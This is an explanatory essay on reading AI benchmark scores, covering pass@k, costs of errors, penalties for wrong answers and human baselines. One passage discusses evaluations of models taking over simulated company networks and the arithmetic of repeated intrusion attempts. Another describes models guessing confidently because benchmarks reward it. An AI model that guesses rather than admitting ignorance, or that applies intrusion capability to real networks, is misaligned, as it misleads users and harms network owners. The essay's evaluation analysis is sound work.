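### One proof is enough

A theorem stays proven, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, while a patient who recovers can fall ill again. A model that finds a proof once in 100 attempts has therefore settled the question as firmly as one that finds it every time. The comparison group is mathematicians, who have tried and failed to solve these problems, so its score is close to zero.

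This makes the results on the Erdős conjectures more impressive than they look. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 2, or 3 percent, and the other four solved none. But Bloom had chosen conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human resolved them. At $300 an attempt and a 3 percent success rate, each solution costs about $10,000.

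The 3 percent also leaves out one of the most notable results. In the same run, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The disproof didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, but the cost of a disproof doesn't affect whether it is valid.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra try most of the conjectures again, sometimes with a larger budget. Including the first run, the results were:

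| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 |
| No. 1 (the one from 1931) | 2 of 4 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

The table contains 14 successes in 192 attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread across about 13 conjectures, but the model solved only 5. It solves some conjectures reliably and others occasionally, and most seem to be beyond it for now. Putting its average success rate into the pass@k formula would therefore greatly overestimate what further attempts would achieve.

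More attempts produced more solutions, at a higher price. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. The budgets and setups varied, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many more solutions further spending would produce.

### How many problems has AI solved, and out of how many?

Announcements of AI discoveries often leave out the failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Each solution would have cost up to $4,000 if the company had tried 20 problems, and up to $200,000 if it had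 tried 1,000.

OpenAI was more open about this in October, when it released hundreds of further results with statistics on the problems it had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9.3 percent. Emerald Book's *The 91% Failure Rate* (2026), an article on a small news site, presented the result as a failure rate and described the model as "a brute-force guessing machine, not a reasoning intellect."

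The arithmetic in that headline is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody can guess a long proof, so the score for guessing is practically zero. OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Mathematicians who read the results were much more impressed than Emerald Book. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the theorems "complete science fiction".

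The 9.3 percent includes partial results, however. Leech and colleagues report that 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions, which is about 5.9 percent of the problems attempted, and another 27 percent settled special cases. Results that came with a complete Lean proof at the time were 42 percent of the 372, or 3.9 percent of the problems attempted. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs by then and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

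The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including failures.

Even a carefully calculated rate depends on which problems the company chose. Leech and colleagues mention a success rate of 45 percent for an earlier OpenAI announcement. Harder problems would also lower the rate, so the lower rate in October need not mean that the model had become worse.

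A fixed list of problems makes it easier to follow progress. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath: Open Problems partly to provide a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). The list had 50 problems at the end of July. The answer to each is something a computer program can check, such as a mathematical object with certain properties. Epoch AI gives each model it tests four attempts at each problem.

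Epoch AI doesn't publish a percentage for each model. It retires a problem once somebody solves it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery, so newer models face a different list. It also estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution its programs could accept. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) concedes that open problems might not suit simple accuracy scores, but argues that each one makes a valuable case study.

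The count of solved problems has also depended on judgement. On 1 May, the official index showed at most one AI solution, according to the forecasting site Metaculus. Epoch AI later removed the first problem that AI had solved, after deciding the problem wasn't notable enough.

The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page records that in August the organisation credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with special properties that mathematicians had long sought. Three people and Anthropic's Claude had worked on it together, and Epoch AI called its decision provisional. A day earlier, it had credited humans with solving a different problem because the solution's authors couldn't separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases and applied it to several problems. Each of these decisions would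 have changed a single percentage score, even if no model had changed.

For the most important problems, the success rate hardly matters. One of OpenAI's October results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger claim, that all the zeros still in question have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models, and mathematicians can use the theorem without knowing how many attempts failed.

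### When one success is enough to do harm

The same arithmetic makes low scores less reassuring in tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt may use only a little computing time.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker needs only one route into a network, but every step along that route has to work. If a route has 10 steps and a model has an 80 percent chance of completing each one, it completes the whole route only 11 percent of the time. But with 30 independent attempts, it has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

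A few failed test runs therefore rule out very little. If a model fails all 10 of its attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail 10 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. To rule out a 5 percent success rate with the same confidence, testers would need 59 failures in a row.

A low score can also become outdated quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. Before April 2026, no model had taken over even its small, weakly defended network. In December, the institute reported that two newer models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run, although they faced no active defenders and a setup error had given them some extra access at the start.

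Active defenders can stop an attacker from trying again after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 20 percent chance of alerting a security team that shuts the attacker out for good. Each attempt then has a 19 percent chance of ending in a shutout (20 percent of the 95 percent that fail). After any other failure, the attacker can try again. Even with no other limit on attempts, the attacker's chance of ever getting in is 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21 percent. Without the security team, it would approach 100 percent as attempts continued.

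## How does the cost of errors decide what score is good enough?

Judged by accuracy, the blood test for cancer loses to a clinic that tells everyone they are healthy. That comparison assumes that missing a cancer is exactly as bad as raising a false alarm. Statisticians avoid that assumption by writing down what each outcome costs, in a table called a cost matrix:

| | Has the cancer | Does not have it |
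|---|---|---|
| Clinic orders a scan | 0 | C(false alarm) |
| Clinic does nothing | C(miss) | 0 |

Correct decisions count as zero here, although scanning a sick person also costs money. The zeros cause no error if C(miss) measures how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to find it, and C(false alarm) measures how much worse it is to scan a healthy person than not to.

Suppose a patient has the cancer with probability *p*. Doing nothing then costs p × C(miss) on average, and a scan costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The scan is the better choice when the first amount is larger, which happens when:

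p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, and it depends only on how much harm one error does relative to the other. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), so a patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 20 percent.

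### The break-even point for the blood test

Among 10,000 people, the clinic that always says "healthy" misses all 100 cancers. The test misses 10 and raises 990 false alarms, or 11 for each of the 90 cancers it finds. The test is therefore the better choice if missing a cancer is worse than raising 11 false alarms.

A clinic could also skip the test and scan everybody. The total cost of each policy, counted in false alarms, is:

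| Cost of one miss | Always say "healthy" | Use the test | Scan everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 100 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| 11 false alarms | 1,100 | 1,100 | 9,900 |
| 100 false alarms | 10,000 | 1,990 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 100,000 | 10,990 | 9,900 |

The top row counts all errors equally, as accuracy does, and the constant guess of "healthy" easily beats the test. If a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the test does about a fifth as much harm as the constant guess. If a miss does more harm than 891 false alarms, the best policy is to scan everyone, which amounts to calling everyone sick and being right 1 percent of the time.

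The best policy also depends on who takes the test. In the specialist clinic, where 30 percent of patients have the cancer, the test misses 300 cases and raises 700 false alarms, while scanning everyone would mean 7,000 needless scans. Scanning everyone is therefore the best policy there if a miss is worse than 21 false alarms. A doctor who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms should use the test on the general public but scan everyone at the specialist clinic, although the test is 90 percent accurate in both groups. A clinic patient with a negative result still has a 1 in 22 chance of cancer, which is too high for that doctor to skip the scan.

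### Net benefit

In 2006, Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a method called decision curve analysis. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that was more informative about clinical value than the usual statistics but easier to use than a full analysis of every consequence.

Their method starts from the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. Someone who would have a scan at a 5 percent risk, but not below it, is in effect treating one missed cancer as equal to 19 false alarms. The threshold *p* therefore supplies the weight for false alarms:

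net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and *n* the number of people. For the blood test in the general population, thresholds of 5 and 10 percent give:

at 5 percent: 0.009 − 0.099 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.0038

at 10 percent: 0.009 − 0.099 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = −0.0020

Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. For people with a 5 percent threshold, the test is as good as one that finds 38 cancers per 10,000 people without any false alarms. For people with a 10 percent threshold, it is worse than no test. The test's net benefit changes from positive to negative at a threshold of 1 in 12, or 8.3 percent, where one missed cancer is as bad as 11 false alarms.

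Ranking yes-or-no tests by accuracy on the same patients is equivalent to ranking them by net benefit at a threshold of 50 percent. At that threshold, a false alarm cancels out a detection, so the blood test's net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099, or −0.09. Adding the share of healthy people, 0.99, gives the test's accuracy, 0.90, and the same sum works for any yes-or-no test. Accuracy therefore ranks tests for someone who would act only if disease were more likely than not, but most people would agree to a cancer scan at a lower risk.

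A decision curve plots the net benefit at every reasonable threshold, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One model's predicted probabilities were somewhat inaccurate, but it was better at ranking men by risk. Given one man with cancer and one without, it gave the man with cancer the higher risk 67 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the other model. A doctor can't easily weigh the better ranking against the inaccurate probabilities, but net benefit combines their effects by counting the cancers found and the needless biopsies.

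The underlying idea is much older. Peirce's 1884 reply to Finley's tornado forecasts also included a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* writes it out:

average profit = (profit × hits − loss × false alarms) ÷ number of forecasts

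Finley's warnings produced 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so they would have done more good than harm if the benefit of a hit was more than about 2.6 times the loss from a false alarm. Dividing Peirce's formula by the profit from a hit gives Vickers and Elkin's net benefit. They mainly added a way to get the weight of a false alarm relative to a hit from the risk at which people would act, so nobody has to put a price on either.

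### Why accuracy rewards guessing

An AI model that answers questions has a similar choice, because it can give an answer or reply "I don't know." Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess can raise the model's score and can't lower it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that language models state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, partly because benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Guessing would be sensible on a benchmark scored by accuracy, since a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

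Their remedy is to choose a confidence level *t*, tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that, and state the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses:

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence level required to answer. A model with a chance *q* of being right can then expect *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a confidence level of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses penalties of up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure.

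This is the same decision rule the clinic uses, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm and the point lost by not answering in place of a missed cancer.

The usual correction for guessing is a mild version of the same penalty. On questions with four options, it corresponds to a confidence level of 25 percent, so answering on a hunch slightly better than chance still raises the expected score. That can be far too lenient if a wrong answer does real damage.

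### Systems that change places

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, the scores they report for OpenAI's GPT-5 imply roughly these results:

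| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| GPT-5 with the check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 28 |

The check lowers GPT-5's accuracy by losing 7 right answers in every 100 questions, but it also avoids 30 wrong ones. It is therefore worth using whenever a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. It also takes three requests to the model instead of one, which accuracy doesn't measure. The ranking of the model with and without the check reversed in the same way for the other three models in the experiment, from Google, xAI and Anthropic.

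Stating the scoring rule in the question also helped. GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 without the check and from 28 to 30 with it. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, the same article reports. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. A model that judged its own knowledge realistically should never do worse than that, so these models, all from 2025, were overconfident.

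The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a current benchmark with a penalty of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on that version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

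The company released a harder version in October 2026, after removing questions that models had largely mastered. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. The published figures imply that it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1 would still be the better choice for someone who loses little from a wrong answer, such as someone who checks every answer anyway. The two models are equally useful when a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

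Looking only at errors can also mislead. Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. On the older version of the benchmark, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A system that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The company's overall index of model intelligence therefore counts both accuracy and avoiding hallucinations, with twice as much weight on accuracy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

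### When acting on a guess is worse than doing nothing

Wrong answers do more damage when a system acts on them. In October 2026, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how accurate a system has to be before acting on its beliefs is better than doing nothing. They used three simulated settings in which a team benefits from knowing something hidden about its members:

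- In task assignment, a coordinator gives jobs to 12 workers whose preferences it has to infer. Workers without an assignment choose jobs for themselves, so the team gets by without a coordinator.
- In a foraging game, six players of different strengths collect food, some of which takes several players to lift. The coordinator decides who should work together.
- In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players give one another hints. Each player secretly follows one of two conventions for reading a hint, and a hint in the wrong convention can lead to a mistake that costs the team a life.

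Beaumaster and Schrater corrupted the beliefs by known amounts and ran 2,000 games for most combinations of accuracy and cost. They scored each team on a scale where 0 is the result of ignoring the beliefs and 1 is the result of having perfectly correct ones. The break-even accuracy is the point where the score crosses zero:

| Setting | A wrong action costs little | A wrong action costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
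| Task assignment | 65.5% (a wasted round) | 77.9% (the worker is out for several rounds) |
| Foraging | 32% (no penalty for a failed lift) | 64% (full penalty) |
| Hanabi | 62% (five lives) | 85% (one life) |

A coordinator that is right 70 percent of the time therefore helps the workers when a wrong assignment only wastes a round, and harms them when it puts a worker out of action. The simplest formula for the break-even point is L ÷ (1 + L), where a wrong action does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good. Beaumaster and Schrater credit this formula to Charles Elkan's earlier work, and it matches Kalai's rule for when to answer. In task assignment, the formula came within 1 percentage point of the measured break-even points. By this formula, a wrong assignment did about 1.9 times as much harm as a right one did good under the mildest penalty, and 3.5 times as much under the harshest.

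Even with the costs fixed, accuracy was a poor guide to whether a real system would help. In task assignment, judging by accuracy would have ruled out systems that helped. Simple trained classifiers were right about only 42 to 53 percent of the workers, well below every break-even point, yet acting on their outputs beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and cost. They often confused workers who wanted the same type of job, which did little damage. Fewer than 0.4 percent of their errors were the costly kind that sends a worker to the wrong type of job. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was 50 percent accurate, also helped at all three cost levels where Beaumaster and Schrater tested it.

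In Hanabi, accuracy was too lenient a test. It would have approved five teams of language models that did worse than a team ignoring the models' beliefs, although two of the five passed only narrowly. Three teammates observe each player, so one who reads the player correctly can make up for another's mistake, but not if all three make the same mistake. When three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 judged players who had received a hint, each copy was wrong 11 percent of the time, and all three were wrong together 9 percent. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened only 0.15 percent of the time.

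Beaumaster and Schrater suggest measuring the cost of errors before using a system. They plant chosen errors in a simulation, one or two at a time, measure the damage, and combine it with how often the system makes those errors, alone and together. Over 20 random splits of the language model data, no clearly harmful team passed this test, while about three per split passed the accuracy rule. But somewhat more teams that would have helped failed this test than failed the accuracy rule, and it needs a simulator, which many real jobs don't have. The evidence comes mostly from games with known hidden facts. Of their 73 preregistered predictions, 48 held and 21 failed. The prediction that break-even accuracy rises with the cost of errors held where they had registered it.

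People playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, showed a similar pattern. When they judged whether messages were lies, they were right 91.4 percent of the time, but trusting every message would have been right 94.9 percent of the time. Acting on their suspicions would still have been better than trusting every message if believing one lie did more harm than six false accusations.

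### What if nobody agrees on the costs?

One objection to these methods is that they replace a simple percentage with numbers that nobody knows. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that the profit and loss in Peirce's formula are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The harm from an error also differs between users. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and consider it impractical to find the ideal penalty for every problem, application and group of users.

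Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so reporting it still means choosing how to weigh the two errors. None of the users may want that weighting.

The usual reply is to report results over a range of costs, as a decision curve does. People often don't need to agree on an exact figure. One doctor might think a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, and another might say 200. Both should use the blood test on the general public, because it is the best of the three policies for any figure between 11 and 891.

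A range of estimates doesn't always settle which test is better. Suppose a stricter blood test detects only 60 percent of cancers but correctly clears 99 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, it finds 60 cancers and raises 99 false alarms. The original test finds 30 more cancers but raises 891 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 30 times as harmful as a false alarm. A doctor who thinks a miss is 20 times as harmful should choose the stricter test, while one who thinks it is 50 times as harmful should choose the original.

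When curves cross, Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, propose summarising each one with an average that gives some thresholds more weight than others. This ranks one test above the other, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the doctor who says 20 has no reason to accept a test that is worse for her patients. If the doctors see both curves, they can at least tell that they disagree about the cost of errors and not about how well the tests work.

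For language models, Kalai and colleagues recommend asking the same questions under several stated penalties for wrong answers, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. One model can then come first at every penalty, because it can adjust how cautious it is. If the penalty were unstated, a cautious model would win under some penalties and a bold one under others. But they acknowledge that people rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model that adjusts well to every stated penalty may still guess when someone asks for a lift's weight limit without mentioning that people are about to step in.

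## What does a comparison with human performance show?

When people can't agree on how serious an error is, the performance of those who already do the work is a practical standard. A program that reads 70 percent of X-rays correctly would be an improvement at a hospital where radiologists get 60 percent right, but dangerous where they get 95 percent right. AI researchers often go further and call a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe this convention in *Position* in order to dispute it.

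Either way, the comparison depends on which people took the test, and under what conditions.

### Which people?

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on AI benchmarks. Some of them differ enormously on the same test:

| Benchmark | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | Online crowd workers | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Experts (an estimate by the benchmark's authors) | 89.8% |
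| MATH, competition problems | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| MATH | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA | People with or studying for PhDs in other fields | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts in the field, tested by GPQA's authors | 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts in the field, recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |

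A model that scores 75 percent on GPQA Diamond scores higher than one group of experts and lower than the other. People from other fields scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, partly because Diamond includes only questions that most non-experts had got wrong.

Pooling people's answers produces still more numbers. Suppose three experts each answer 70 percent of the questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent:

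- All three are right on 0.7³, or 34 percent of the questions.
- The majority is right on 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78 percent.
- At least one of them is right on 1 − 0.3³, or 97 percent.

Together with the individual average of 70 percent, these give four possible values for "expert level" from the same three people. The highest is equivalent to pass@3, with three people instead of three attempts, and the group can only achieve it if someone can tell which of the three answers is right.

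The Policy Lab also tried to place people and models on a single scale of ability. When it used all its benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans and have historically been hard for AI, while the experts had taken hard science tests. The ranking made sense only after the lab restricted the analysis mainly to technical and scientific benchmarks. So when a model is "above human level" on one benchmark and "below human level" on another, the difference may be due more to who took each test than to the model.

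### ARC-AGI-2 has two human scores

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize (2025) published human scores of 60 percent for the average test-taker and 100 percent for a "human panel".

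The best AI systems scored about 3 percent that May, so it made no difference which of the two human scores a reader compared them with. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8 percent. The choice now matters because all three scores are far above the average test-taker's and below the panel's.

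The panel scored 100 percent because of how ARC Prize selected the puzzles, not because one group of people solved them all. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people tried each candidate puzzle on average, and the organisation kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved within two attempts. If the public had been much worse at the puzzles, ARC Prize would have discarded more of them, and the panel would still have scored 100 percent.

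The selection does show that people can solve each puzzle, which is what ARC Prize wanted to establish. It doesn't show that any one person could solve them all, and some very hard puzzles could have got in by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two out of nine test-takers solve it is:

1 − (8/9)^9 − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)^8 ≈ 26 percent

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on one set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the earlier version, and that between them they solved every puzzle in it. The average test-taker scored 64.2 percent on another set.

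Even the average human score depends on which attempts researchers include and how they average them. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at test grids and succeeded 62 percent of the time. Those attempts included grids from candidate puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. On the puzzles it kept, the success rate was 66 percent across all attempts, or 75 percent when averaged puzzle by puzzle. These last two figures can differ because some puzzles had more attempts than others. For example, if both people who tried an easy puzzle solved it, and 4 of the 10 who tried a hard one solved it, the average across puzzles is 70 percent, but only half of the attempts succeeded.

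GPT-6.2 scores well above all of these averages, but a model with 70 percent would be above some and below others. ARC Prize set a target of 85 percent for the competition it runs on the benchmark, and the average test-taker would have missed it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the target in the 2026 contest, the best with 91.25 percent.

### Pay, time, tools and attempts

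ARC Prize paid the ARC-AGI-2 test-takers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A typical attempt took 2.3 minutes and succeeded 62 percent of the time, so someone who moved on to a new puzzle could expect to earn about $1.35 a minute. Spending four more minutes on a hard puzzle therefore cost slightly more in expected earnings than the $5 for solving it. The study counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so giving up quickly lowered the human score. Chollet and colleagues observed that most people worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, but they could have done that and still given up early.

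Payment may also have affected the human scores in *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark in which people and language models solve detective cases. The researchers paid the winner of each case double, and later suspected that this had discouraged players who saw little chance of winning. Players who spent longer also scored higher: taking 75 minutes instead of 50 was associated with an overall score 0.60 points higher, when the average was 1.43. The slower players may have been more able, but a strict time limit could well have lowered the human baseline.

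Conditions can vary widely even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for visual reasoning, compares AI systems with people on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | Up to 30 minutes per game |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | 2 minutes per game |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Each answered all 388 questions |

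A person who needs five minutes to understand a new game would do badly on AI GameStore and might do well on ARC-AGI-3.

A fair comparison also depends on the tools and background information each side has. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists worked in teams on problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. They had four and a half hours and internet access. A model without internet access would be at a disadvantage against them, just as people working from memory would be at an unfair disadvantage against a model that could search the web.

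*SciPredict* (2026) compared how well models and human experts predict the results of scientific experiments. The experts received questions in their own fields and answered each one twice, first without background information and then with it. The paper tested the models under the same two conditions.

An extra attempt can raise a human score as much as an AI score. Someone with a 60 percent chance of success on each of two independent attempts has an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once. ARC Prize therefore allows both people and AI systems two attempts on ARC-AGI-2.

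Many human baselines come from very few people. The perfect human score that the Policy Lab lists for VPCT, a visual reasoning test, comes from three volunteers. Six of the 10 people who tried one ARC-AGI-3 game finished it, so the share of the public who could finish it might plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. Averaging over many games narrows the range for the whole benchmark, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative group of players.

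### What a reader should be able to find

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Their requirements for human baselines would suit almost any benchmark. A report should describe the people and how the researchers recruited them, give their scores, explain how their test differed from the AI's, and say what the researchers did to get good performance from them, including pay, training and time limits. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

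Reports should give the spread of human scores as well as the average. If half of the experts score 50 percent and the other half score 90, a model that scores 70 percent matches their average, but it is 20 points above half of them and 20 points below the rest.

McCaslin and colleagues complain that some companies have described models as "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard and found noticeable differences. It suggested that companies could easily fix many of the problems by copying one another's best practices.

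### Scores with the comparison built in

Some benchmarks use human performance to define the score itself, so 100 percent does not mean that every answer was right. On ARC-AGI-3, the score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number that people needed. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize switched to the median player because it found that one lucky early choice could let a player finish in very few actions.

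In the 25 games whose data ARC Prize has published, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. The human baseline for each level is a median that leaves out anyone who didn't complete that level, so the more successful players set the baseline for later levels. A system that matches it does better than a typical member of the public, who often gets stuck. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people beat every game.

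The score also barely reflects how far a system exceeds the human baseline, because ARC Prize caps the credit for each level at 115 percent. With the more generous harness, GPT-6 Astra averaged 51.7 percent fewer moves per level than the median human baseline, according to R&D World. A system that needed only slightly fewer moves than people could get almost the same score.

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals. A model produces a piece of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and experts in that occupation compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. If the graders always pick a winner, a score of 50 percent means they preferred the model's work as often as the professional's, as would be expected between two equally good lawyers. A model with that score may still have completed every task. A score of 100 percent would mean that graders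 never preferred the professional's work.

The score a model needs to match human professionals depends on how ties are counted. If graders call 20 percent of the comparisons a tie, a model that is as good as the professionals will score 40 percent when only wins count and 60 percent when ties count too. OpenAI's headline figures for GDPval have counted both wins and ties, so a model needs somewhat more than 50 percent to match the professionals. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

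The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay. A project counts as a success if judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

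Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent would be 41.3 percent of a professional's score only if a professional scored 100. Suppose a second freelancer, just as skilled as the first, did all the same projects. If the judges strictly compared the two versions, the second freelancer would score 50 percent plus half the share of ties. If they accepted anything of professional quality, the score might be 90 percent or more. Fable 5.2's score would be close to the second freelancer's in the first case and less than half of it in the second.

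The headline results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't include a score for a second professional doing the same projects. Researchers could measure one by commissioning a sample of the projects again and mixing the new versions in with the AI's work for judging. The result would also show how much disagreement among judges lowers everyone's score.

### Does beating people mean a task is solved?

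The FrontierMath teams together solved 35 percent of the problems they tried. A model that solved 40 percent would beat them and still leave most of the problems unsolved. The same people might have solved many more problems in a month, so their score isn't the limit of what mathematicians can do. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 easily beats the average test-taker but still misses about 1 in 24 puzzles, even though at least two ordinary people solved each of them.

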